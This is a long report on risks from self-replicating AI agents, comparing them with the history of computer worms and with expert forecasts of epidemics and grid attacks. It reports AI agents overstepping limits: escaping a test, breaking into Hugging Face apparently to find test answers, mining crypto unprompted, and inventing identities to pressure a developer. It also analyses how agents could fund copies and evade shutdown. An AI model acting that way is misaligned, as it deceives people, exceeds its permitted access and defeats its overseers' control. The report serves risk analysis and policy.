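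Criminal businesses do recover from takedowns. According to Europol, after police closed a large illegal online market in June 2025 and two others shut down, a new one opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. But the people who rebuild such markets have contacts, savings and reputations that survive the loss of a server. Malicious software may be becoming more persistent too. Anthropic found that a suspected Russian espionage group had set AI agents to rework its malicious software whenever security products detected it. But people had built that system and still adjusted it, and no agent in the replication experiments had to survive a real takedown.

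These conditions interact, because an agent that gets shut down often has to earn its replacement costs quickly. A rough test of whether a group of such agents could grow is:

replacements each agent can fund = daily profit × days before shutdown ÷ cost of setting up a replacement

In an invented example, an agent that makes a $40 profit a day, runs for 10 days and needs $500 to set up a successor can fund only 0.8 replacements, so the group dies out. If each agent runs for 20 days, it can fund 1.6 replacements and the group grows. How quickly agents are shut down can therefore matter as much as how persuasive they are. There are no public data to replace these figures with real ones.

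There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent that both runs scams and copies itself. The scam operations that companies have described relied on human staff, and the agents that copied themselves in experiments did not steal money to fund the copying. This is only moderately reassuring, because the companies that publish most of the evidence would not see an agent running on an open-weight model, and its victims would probably report an ordinary scam.

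### Two agents that broke the rules in 2026

Two incidents can look like early versions of the scenario. In March, a team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. In August, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the agent that targeted real software developers during a UK AI Security Institute test had invented online identities to pressure one of them.

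Neither incident involved a self-funding scam agent. The mining agent used computers its developers had given it, and the published account mentions no fraud or self-replication. The agent in the British test deceived a real person, but it was trying to complete its assigned task, not to make money, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Still, the incidents make it harder to argue that an agent would seek money or deceive strangers only if told to.

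### Can many small thefts amount to a catastrophe?

Scams by an AI agent and its copies could add up to a catastrophe when measured by total losses. They could take $1 billion by stealing an average of $20,699, the FBI's figure, from about 48,000 people, which is roughly a tenth of the number who complained to the FBI about online fraud in 2025. At $35 each, they would need more than 28 million victims. Human organisations already reach this scale. According to ASIS International, Europol estimates that one criminal group, Black Axe, takes in billions of euros a year through many small operations. The law may still not treat such thefts as one catastrophe, for the reasons given earlier.

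But one country alone already records more than $20 billion in reported losses a year, and few people call that a catastrophe, however ruinous it is for individual victims. The losses build up gradually, which gives banks and police time to respond. Some of the money an agent took would otherwise have gone to human scammers, so the added harm would be smaller than the agent's total takings. Automation could also replace forced labour, one of the worst features of the present industry, though the gangs might then exploit people in other ways.

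For these reasons, the more serious worry is what an agent could do once it can fund itself. An unpaid bill is one of the ordinary things that stop a misbehaving program, but an agent with its own income could pay its bills. It could also buy services or hire people for work it couldn't do itself. Thousands of copies that had learned to earn money and avoid shutdown would also be valuable to anyone who took control of them, including a government.

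The scenario becomes catastrophic mainly if agents learn to survive for months and can use that time to do something much worse than fraud. Success at fraud does not demonstrate these abilities, and the scam studies so far have not measured them. Agents that lived by stealing would create a steady stream of complaints for investigators to follow. Fooling a buyer in three messages is also very different from disabling a power station's safety systems, and money alone would not get a terrorist group the material for a nuclear weapon.

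## Computer worms from 1988 to today

Self-copying programs were escaping control long before AI agents existed, so there is a record of how far they spread, what they cost and what stopped them. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) traces the word "worm" to the "tapeworms" in *The Shockwave Rider*, a 1975 science fiction novel. Researchers at Xerox borrowed the word for programs that moved between machines to do useful work. Unlike a worm, a *virus* attaches itself to another program and runs only when someone runs that program.

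### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University, began writing a program to break into other people's computers and copy itself onto them. He wanted to show how poor the internet's security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says instead that he wanted to measure the size of the network. In both accounts, he did not mean to damage anything. He intended the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed.

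Too many copies on one computer would have exposed the worm, so it checked whether each machine already had one. Morris expected administrators to protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. People typically switched their computers off every week or two, which should have cleared the extra copies.

He underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. Spafford records that one computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts to infect it in seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 extra copies on it.

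Morris released the worm on the evening of 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. By midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and an army research laboratory. The machine that linked the University of Utah to the internet soon had 100 jobs waiting. Such machines usually had fewer than ten at night. Princeton's main computer crashed. The worm's copies left computers too busy to do anything else, but they destroyed no files. Experts told Congress's audit office, the GAO, that a few changes could have made the worm erase files or stay hidden for weeks (*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, 1989).

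Nobody counted the computers infected by the 1988 worm. The usual figures, 6,000 machines and 10% of the internet, both come from a single guess. Someone at MIT estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the machines there, and others applied that share to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet, although not every site had as many vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, or 2% to 5%. *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) gives a range of 6% to 10%.

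The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range is too low, because two government laboratories alone put their losses at $72,500 and $100,000. Most of the money went on staff time.

### The response, the trial and the first emergency team

University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm, with no plan and no one in charge. Morris soon realised it was out of control, and a friend at Harvard posted anonymous instructions for killing it. By then the worm had clogged the network so badly that the warning took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but cut them off from news of a fix.

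Researchers at Berkeley sent out a partial fix before six the next morning. Purdue University found that the worm was reinfecting machines with the fix because it had another way in. People at Berkeley and MIT had known about the other way in for more than 12 hours but had not announced it. Most sites were clear by Friday evening, two days after the release, though some had still not reconnected all their computers almost a month later.

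A Cornell inquiry decided that Morris probably had not meant to cause the chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. In 1990 he became the first person convicted by a jury under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The GAO had doubted that the law would apply, since prosecutors had never used it against a self-spreading program and it left important terms undefined. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause harm, but the court ruled that it only had to prove he meant to break in. He was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Computerwoche's *Where Is Robert Morris Now* reports that Spafford later called this too harsh considering what others had done since.

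Within a week of the outbreak, two computer scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a permanent team for such emergencies, to be called the National Computer Infection Action Team. Claims Journal (2015) reports that DARPA's deputy director for research agreed on 14 November to start one at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It became the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. By the following spring it had a five-person centre and more than 100 specialists on call, but no authority to give orders.

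Other organisations copied the idea, and in 1990 the teams formed an international forum, FIRST, which later grew to 313 teams in 68 countries. The Foundation for American Innovation describes this as about 15 years of slow work, with trust as the main difficulty. The people who stopped the Morris worm could rely on personal contacts, but later teams had to share details of their weaknesses with strangers.

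### How an outbreak grows

Worms got much faster after 1988, and researchers needed a way to predict how quickly one could spread. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, a paper from 2002, derived a model from data on the Code Red worm of the previous year. Its standard form is the equation that biologists use for a population with limited room to grow:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

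- *t* is the time since the worm's release.
- *I* is the number of infected machines at that time.
- *dI/dt* is the speed at which that number is rising, for example in machines per second.
- *N* is the number of machines the worm is able to infect, including those it has infected already.
- *β* (beta) is the number of new machines that each infected machine infects per second while almost every target is still clean.

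The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. At the start it is close to 1, so the outbreak grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/β seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Once the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines, half of its attempts on vulnerable machines reach ones it has already infected, so each copy produces new infections at half the original rate. Growth then slows towards zero as *I* approaches *N*. The model assumes that copies choose targets at random, all work at the same rate and are never removed.

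### Slammer in numbers

Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. That makes β about 0.08 per second, or 4.9 per minute.

The worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Starting from one machine, 16 doublings give 65,536, so reaching 75,000 takes slightly more than 16:

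16.2 doublings × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds, or about 2.3 minutes

Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines. The equation predicts about 2.7 minutes, even allowing for the shrinking number of uninfected targets. The worm's own traffic explains much of the difference. Early on, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million a second, but the total peaked at about 55 million after roughly three minutes because the copies were competing for the same internet connections and some networks had failed under the load.

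Many administrators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, even on a Saturday, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could, so they did not slow its spread. They had far more time to respond to Code Red, whose infections doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, it would take about 11 hours to grow from one machine to the 359,000 it infected.

Slammer caused disruption by flooding networks with traffic, although it carried no instructions to destroy anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the traffic led to cancelled flights, put some of Bank of America's cash machines out of service and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. The worm also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and knocked out a safety display for nearly five hours. The plant was already shut down for repairs, and the display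 only showed information to the operators. The worm was comparatively easy to remove. An expert told IT World Canada that administrators could restart the database server, install the fix or close the worm's route in.

### Seven outbreaks compared

The table's figures for reach are not strictly comparable because researchers counted computers in some outbreaks and internet addresses or pieces of software in others. Most of the damage figures are rough.

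| Worm | Reach | Speed | Damage | Apparent intent | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 computers | Doubled every 37 minutes | Defaced websites and clean-up costs | Vandalism and an attack on the White House website | Its own timetable, then software fixes |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 computers | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | Network failures that disrupted flights and cash machines | Unknown | Traffic filters, restarts and fixes |
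| Conficker (2008) | Millions of computers | Weeks to months | Mostly clean-up costs | Probably crime | Companies cut it off from its makers, but copies survived for years |
| Stuxnet (discovered 2010) | About 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran | Months | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme | Fixes, and a stop date in 2012 that its makers had built in |
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Most of them within a day or so | Often put at $4 billion or more | Extortion | A researcher set off its "kill switch" |
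| NotPetya (2017) | Organisations in more than 60 countries | Hours | About $10 billion | Sabotage of Ukraine, disguised as extortion | Victims disconnected and rebuilt their networks |
| Shai-Hulud (2025 and 2026) | Hundreds of software packages | 84 infected releases in six minutes | Stolen login details, total cost unknown | Theft of login details | Removal of infected packages and cancelled logins, but it came back |

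The number of computers a worm infects is a poor guide to the damage it does. Conficker infected far more computers than NotPetya, but its makers did little with them beyond sending spam and selling fake security software. Stuxnet did almost nothing on most of the machines it infected, because its makers designed it to interfere only with a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has confirmed this.

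WannaCry locked people's files and demanded payment. It disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The worm stopped spreading within hours, largely by luck. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in its code, hoping to track infections. The worm turned out to be checking whether that address existed, and shut itself down if it did.

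NotPetya had no such switch. Attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for taxes, and it spread through the internal networks of international firms with offices in Ukraine. It demanded a ransom but had no working way to restore the files. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The company recovered a crucial part of its network records only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one copy offline before the worm arrived. The US charges against Russian officers over the Ukrainian blackouts also covered NotPetya.

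### Worms in shared software

The newest worms spread through *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public libraries. Programmers build applications largely out of these packages. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud infected at least 187 packages in npm, a library for the JavaScript language. When a programmer installed one, the worm stole login details and posted them publicly, according to Krebs on Security (2025). If it gained access to the programmer's account, it could also infect other packages that person maintained. The victims included CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against malicious software.

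A new version appeared that November. In under 24 hours, it led to almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed repositories (the online folders where programmers keep their projects), according to CyberScoop. SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack* gives a higher number of packages and adds that this version erased a victim's personal files if it could not spread any further. npm's operators were already tightening access. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) notes that they had set 9 December as the deadline for cancelling an older type of login key.

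The worm survived, and on 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 infected releases across 42 packages in six minutes, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. By the end of that day the worm had spread to 169 npm packages and to a second library, for Python. Its code became public the next day and other people began making their own versions, so it will be harder to tell who is behind any future wave.

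The package counts are much lower than Conficker's millions of computers, but thousands of companies may install a single popular package, and they install it deliberately from a source they trust. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the total cost.

### What a worst-case worm might cost

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both worked on the Slammer study, estimated how much damage a well-funded attacker could do with a destructive worm. Their hypothetical worm attacked a widely used part of Microsoft Windows, corrupted files, wiped disks and left some computers unable to start. They thought it could plausibly cause $50 billion or more in direct economic damage, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004). That figure is based on the lower values they tried for their assumptions. A message to a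 mailing list for network operators, *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, gives their full range as $52 billion to $103 billion.

NotPetya resembled Weaver and Paxson's imaginary worm in many ways. A state made it, it exploited a widely used part of Windows, and it destroyed data on purpose. The White House estimated that it cost about $10 billion worldwide. That is a fifth of Weaver and Paxson's lower figure for the United States alone, or about 15% after adjusting for inflation between 2004 and 2017. One likely reason for the gap is that NotPetya spread mainly inside the networks of organisations with links to Ukraine and did not search the whole internet for victims. WannaCry did, but the kill switch cut the outbreak short.

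No worm since 2004 appears to have caused close to $50 billion in damage, but the figure isn't absurd. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. A worst-case worm would have done nearly as much damage as the low estimate for that whole year.

All these totals depend heavily on what the estimator counts. The mailing-list message also quotes a consultancy, mi2g, which put the cost of the 2003 Sobig outbreak at $37.1 billion. If that were right, Sobig, an email worm that few people now remember, would have cost nearly four times as much as NotPetya and most of the worst-case total. The message's writer was sceptical, because some people rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year anyway, and questioned whether a worm would add much to a cost already allowed for. NotPetya's total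 is easier to believe because several of its largest victims each reported losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Old flaws, unintended victims and few deaths

Most of the worms in the table exploited flaws that already had a fix. Microsoft had published fixes about a month before the Code Red and Conficker outbreaks and about six months before Slammer's. WannaCry and NotPetya used the same flaw, which Microsoft had fixed in March 2017, two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya.

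In its 1989 report, the GAO had already described why people don't install fixes. The staff responsible were often part-timers with other work to do, and a fix could introduce new errors. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, so users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Prompt updates would have prevented most of the infections, since these worms, unlike the AI-driven worm of 2026, could not look for another way in.

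Software updates would not have stopped every worm. Stuxnet used several flaws that Microsoft did not know about. NotPetya also stole passwords as it spread, so one computer without the updates could give it access to fully updated ones. Shai-Hulud also depended on stolen logins, and installing the latest version of a package could infect a computer.

Several worms went further than their makers seem to have wanted. Morris lost control of his within hours because he chose one number badly. Stuxnet's makers targeted a single underground plant, but copies escaped from it and helped researchers discover the operation. NotPetya hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. WannaCry reached many victims, as extortionists would want, but it earned its makers only about $140,000 in the weeks after the attack, a tiny fraction of the damage it caused. Government agencies made at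 least two of these worms, and their experience and money did not prevent such surprises.

None of the eight worms, including Morris's, caused mass deaths. WannaCry is the best-studied case because it hit so many hospitals. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared English hospital records from before, during and after the attack. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but deaths did not rise significantly. Such a study could miss a few deaths, or harm that appeared only months later, but not hundreds of deaths in a week.

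Eight outbreaks are too few to rule out a deadly one. Even if each had carried a 10% chance of causing mass deaths, there would have been a 43% chance that none of them did. But these eight are among the most damaging of a much larger number of worms, which suggests that the true chance per worm is well below 10%.

The death toll is also low partly because some makers chose not to put destructive code in their worms. Morris's worm and Slammer had none, and Moore and colleagues thought Slammer's effects would probably have been far more severe if it had. NotPetya is a better test of how deadly a worm can be, because it was built to destroy data and reached hospitals in Ukraine and the United States. Doctors lost access to patient records and postponed operations, but they could still treat people using paper.

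## How far the comparison with computer worms holds

The history of computer worms suggests an argument for acting early against AI agents that copy themselves:

1. Individuals released worms, sometimes losing control of them, and the worms spread faster than anyone could respond.
2. Serious safeguards came only after the damage.
3. AI agents that copy themselves share the features that made worms harmful.
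4. So safeguards should come first this time.

The history of computer worms supports parts of this argument, but it doesn't show whether the first serious accident with a self-copying agent would be as easy to survive as the Morris worm was.

### Who released worms, and when the safeguards came

Individuals released many of the early worms. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examine 17 major worms and attribute three to individual hackers and, less confidently, another five. Thirteen of the 17 appeared between 1999 and 2004. The only two after 2008 were WannaCry and NotPetya, which they attribute to states. The list covers only worms with at least one damage estimate above $800 million and ends in 2023, so it leaves out Shai-Hulud.

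The individuals who used to release worms probably lost the ability to do so rather than the desire. In 2003 Microsoft responded to worms by issuing fixes on a regular schedule. A year later it changed the default update setting in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. Email filters blocked many of the worms that spread as attachments. By one estimate, ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, took one person two weeks of work. Halstead and Righetti think the later worms WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a year of work at the skill level of a state agency.

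Those defences came after the damage, as argued, but other safeguards already existed and didn't help enough. The law under which Morris was convicted was two years old when he released his worm, and fixes were available before most of the big outbreaks. NotPetya exploited a flaw that had become widely known through WannaCry about six weeks earlier.

Microsoft's change to Windows XP worked because one company could make it for millions of people at once. The 2017 fix failed to protect NotPetya's victims partly because thousands of organisations each had to install it. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can also change the rules for every user at once. After an open-weight release, safety depends on many separate decisions, as it did with the 2017 fix.

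### Feature by feature

This comparison covers agents that carry a model with them or use one that a company hosts. It leaves out self-copying text.

| Feature | Ordinary worm | AI agent that copies itself | Which is more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and computing needs | Runs on almost any vulnerable computer | Needs a large model and usually a specialised chip, unless a company hosts the model | Worm |
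| Speed | Doubles in seconds at its fastest | Probably takes days to double | Worm |
| Behaviour | Mostly fixed at release | Can choose a new method for each target | AI agent |
| Does one fix stop the spread? | Often | Rarely | AI agent |
| Can one party shut it down? | Rarely | Yes with a hosted model, no with a copied open-weight one | Depends on the model |
| Does it need identical software on its targets? | Usually | Much less | AI agent |
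| Visibility | Obvious if it floods networks, otherwise easy to miss | Large transfers and heavy computing could reveal it | Probably the worm |
| Range of harm | What its maker programmed | Whatever the model can work out how to do | AI agent |

Most of these differences arise because the agent depends on a large model. This makes it slow and easier to notice, but also lets it solve new problems, so it is more versatile and harder to stop.

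The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. Qwen3.6-27B, the small open-weight model that copied itself in the Palisade test, takes up about 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, roughly 70 million times as much. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, expects the advantage this size gives defenders to shrink as models get smaller and better. If he is right, AI agents will lose the differences that make them safer than worms while becoming better at adapting.

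Slow growth gives defenders time to respond, but it helps only if they use that time. The University of Toronto's AI worm took about five days to infect half of its test network, according to Gizmodo. Suppose an AI worm doubles every three days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices, and a security company notices it at 1,000 machines. Defenders would then have about 19 days before it reached 75,000, the number Slammer infected. At its initial rate, Slammer needed 53 seconds for the same growth. But the AI worm would have been spreading for a month before anyone noticed it. Conficker also grew over weeks and months, and it still infected millions of computers.

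A company whose computers run a mix of software has some protection against an ordinary worm, but less against an AI worm that can adapt to each machine. The AI worm still needs to find a weakness, and O'Reilly pointed out that monitoring and login barriers at real companies could greatly change the outcome.

Adaptive agents may also share a weakness, because a decoy that fools one copy might fool every copy that runs the same model. The replication experiments had no defenders who could try such a decoy.

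Worms could seldom be shut down all at once, and WannaCry's kill switch was a lucky exception. A company that hosts an AI model has a deliberate kill switch for the agents that rely on it, which is the clearest way in which some AI agents are safer than worms.

An AI agent can do more kinds of harm than a worm because it can change its plans. The Morris worm contained no instructions to destroy files and could not have invented any. An agent that started out stealing computing power could later turn to fraud or sabotage, so its maker's restraint would offer less protection. But worms can be ruinous without adapting, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

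AI could also help people write ordinary worms. Halstead and Righetti studied this danger, excluding worms that can rewrite themselves after release. In their view, the main obstacle to making a destructive worm is finding a way to take control of a very common program without its users doing anything. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya overcame that obstacle with tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Claude Mythos, without safeguards, would let many moderately skilled hackers overcome it too. Once released, such a worm would need no AI model and would be as small and fast as the old ones, so the reassuring rows of the table would not apply to it.

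### What people have used the Morris worm to argue

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. At a security conference on 5 August, former NSA cybersecurity director Rob Joyce called the breach "the most consequential hack" since the Morris worm, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026).

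That would be plainly wrong as a claim about damage, since NotPetya alone cost about $10 billion. It makes more sense as a claim about a turning point, and Joyce also called the incident a "watershed moment". The comparison with the Morris worm is still loose, because the incident directly affected a handful of organisations and the summary of Hugging Face's timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) mentions no self-copying. The main similarity is that in both cases an experiment escaped from the people running it.

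Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes that blog, used the analogy to ask why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the law that convicted Morris. One answer is that Morris meant to break into other people's computers, while OpenAI apparently did not mean its models to enter Hugging Face. The precedent therefore fits badly, and it is still unsettled who is responsible when an AI system breaks in on its own. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

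In June, before the Hugging Face incident, Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security non-profit, compared the Toronto worm to Morris's. He told Goldman that both worms were a wake-up call, but he recommended that companies spend more on fixing their software, which would be sound advice whether or not anyone restricted AI.

The Foundation for American Innovation used the same history in August to argue against hasty bans. It regards the Morris worm as a lucky accident because the worm was domestic, fairly cheap and easy to understand, and prompted the United States to prepare for malicious attacks. The think tank borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that complex systems will fail however well people manage them. Perrow thought that some technologies might need redesigning or abandoning.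 The Foundation replies that society can accept the accidents and learn from them. It fears that banning whole categories of experiment would slow progress without making anyone safer, and would rather build the capacity to respond when an experiment escapes.

The response to worms worked, which is an important point in this view's favor. Microsoft's changes after 2003 made worms much harder to release, and nobody had to ban research on them. But the Foundation's account also shows how slowly people can learn from accidents. The first emergency response team began with four part-time workers, some with no background in security. When the Melissa worm struck more than a decade later, much of the world still had no such team. The Foundation concedes that malicious groups of agents would differ from OpenAI's and that there won't be two decades to prepare this time. It too wants institutions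 in place before a malicious attack, so it disagrees with supporters of early restrictions more about the kind of safeguard than about timing.

Small accidents are useful warnings only if somebody acts on them. Axios reports that an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face began less than two weeks later. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signs could have led to a quicker response. This weakens the case for relying on the visibility of AI agents, because the people best placed to see the problem saw it and let the test continue.

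Outsiders might never learn the cause of an accident. OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, only five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. This conflicts with the Foundation's account that the truth emerged weeks later in a conference talk. A criminal would have had no reason to come forward, so the quick answer in this case is little evidence of how fast investigators would identify a hostile agent.

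Others saw the incident as the warning that should lead to regulation. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that AI developers had long expected something like it and still don't know how to prevent it. Another article in Fortune (2026) reported that some experts had thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make policymakers act. Both accounts fit the second step of the argument, in which safeguards come only after damage.

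Fatimah reports, however, that in June, before the break-in, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems ahead of their public release. Because the break-in happened during a company's internal testing and the model mainly responsible was not public, a review before release would not necessarily have caught the problem. Safeguards therefore have to cover the right stage of development as well as come early.

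The Morris analogy may also make the AI accidents look more exceptional than they are. Morris was one student acting alone, but within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Similar accidents at several companies suggest a problem with how the industry trains and tests models, which would remain even if one company were luckier or more careful.

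Laboratory demonstrations can provide some of the same warning without harming anyone. The Toronto researchers say their worm could help the world prepare for malicious AI software (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*).

### Power, water and weapons

The analogy is much weaker for attacks on power and water, because a program that spreads well may still be unable to cause a long outage. Halstead and Righetti chose to study worms that damage data partly because these depend on one narrow skill, whereas attacks on infrastructure require many. Stuxnet had to wreck machinery, and its software alone cost between millions and tens of millions of dollars. The head of the CIA at the time put the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including mock centrifuges for testing. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worm that damages data costs several orders of magnitude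 less.

Worm history is a better guide to accidental disruption, such as Slammer's effect on the safety display at a nuclear plant. An escaped agent could cause similar disruption, or prompt a precautionary shutdown like Colonial Pipeline's, without any knowledge of how the industrial equipment works. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials and security experts said that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could let a similar accident reach US government networks.

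Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons do not replicate, and a second bomb needs as much material as the first. Only the knowledge of how to make them is easy to copy. Once a model containing that knowledge has been released with open weights, it is as hard to withdraw as the published code of a worm.

A contagious disease does replicate, and the equation for a worm's early growth also describes an epidemic reasonably well. In both cases, stopping the first few infections prevents many later ones. But recovery is very different. NotPetya's victims could wipe their computers and start again, whereas deaths from an epidemic are permanent, and a new vaccine usually takes at least many months to develop, test and manufacture. The Foundation's case for learning from accidents depends on the accidents doing little harm, which might not be true of an accidental epidemic.

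Individuals' willingness to release worms doesn't carry over to biological weapons either. Halstead and Righetti judge that about a quarter of the 17 worms were clearly attempts to make money and about an eighth seem to have been attempts to show off. Someone who would crash strangers' computers for profit or prestige might never consider starting an epidemic that could kill their own family.

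## How likely and how severe experts, companies and governments judge the threats

Halstead and Righetti find two data-destroying worms since 2009 that cost $1 billion or more, which suggests about a 13% chance of a major attack each year. That figure is shaky because both worms struck in 2017 and used the same leaked tool. There is no record of anyone starting an epidemic with AI's help, or of a month-long blackout, so estimates of how likely those are depend on asking people.

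### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys specialists alongside *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises its 2025 study, in which 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how various advances in AI would change that chance.

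| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, although most years would have no such epidemic. The safeguards in the last row are closed weights, protections against tricks that get past a model's refusals, and a legal requirement that DNA manufacturers screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these safeguards would remove about 89% of the risk that AI had added, assuming that nobody can download a comparable model.

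Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the study's estimate of the risk for 2028 is therefore 1.5%.

Later forecasts stayed below that level. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people around the Active Site laboratory trial, and their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. They expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5% did. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with a median guess of 40%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

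The comparison is loose because the two panels differed and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, people seem to predict a large jump when they imagine a test result and barely react when it arrives. The panelists may instead have decided in the meantime that the test mattered less than they had thought. They still took laboratory evidence seriously, and said they would raise the estimate to 1.3% if half of the novices completed the core tasks.

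GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives similar figures, estimating that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. FRI also helped run a survey for that paper, so the two sets of estimates are not fully independent.

### Forecasts of cyberattacks and other disasters

Halstead and Righetti worked with FRI on a smaller survey about computer worms, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They asked how likely a worm would be to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build the kind of tool behind WannaCry and NotPetya. The median expert estimate was 41%, about 3.5 times the experts' estimate without that AI advance. The median superforecaster estimate was 15%, three times the superforecasters' estimate without it.

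Those answers assumed an open-weight model with no safeguards. Respondents thought that using a closed model with safeguards or giving defenders a four-month head start would lower the risk, but they disagreed widely about how much. The median expert put the expected damage from such worms at $15 billion in 2026, even without further progress in AI. That is roughly ten times what one would expect from past experience, and Halstead and Righetti reject it as implausible.

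The severity of a catastrophic blackout is easier to estimate than its likelihood. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* calculates that causing $100 billion of damage would require cutting power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. It estimates that such a blackout would be about 10,000 times larger than any caused by a recorded cyberattack. The 2015 attack in Ukraine is consistent with this estimate. It cut power to 225,000 customers for six hours, or about 1.4 million customer-hours, compared with nearly 17 billion person-hours in the hypothetical blackout.

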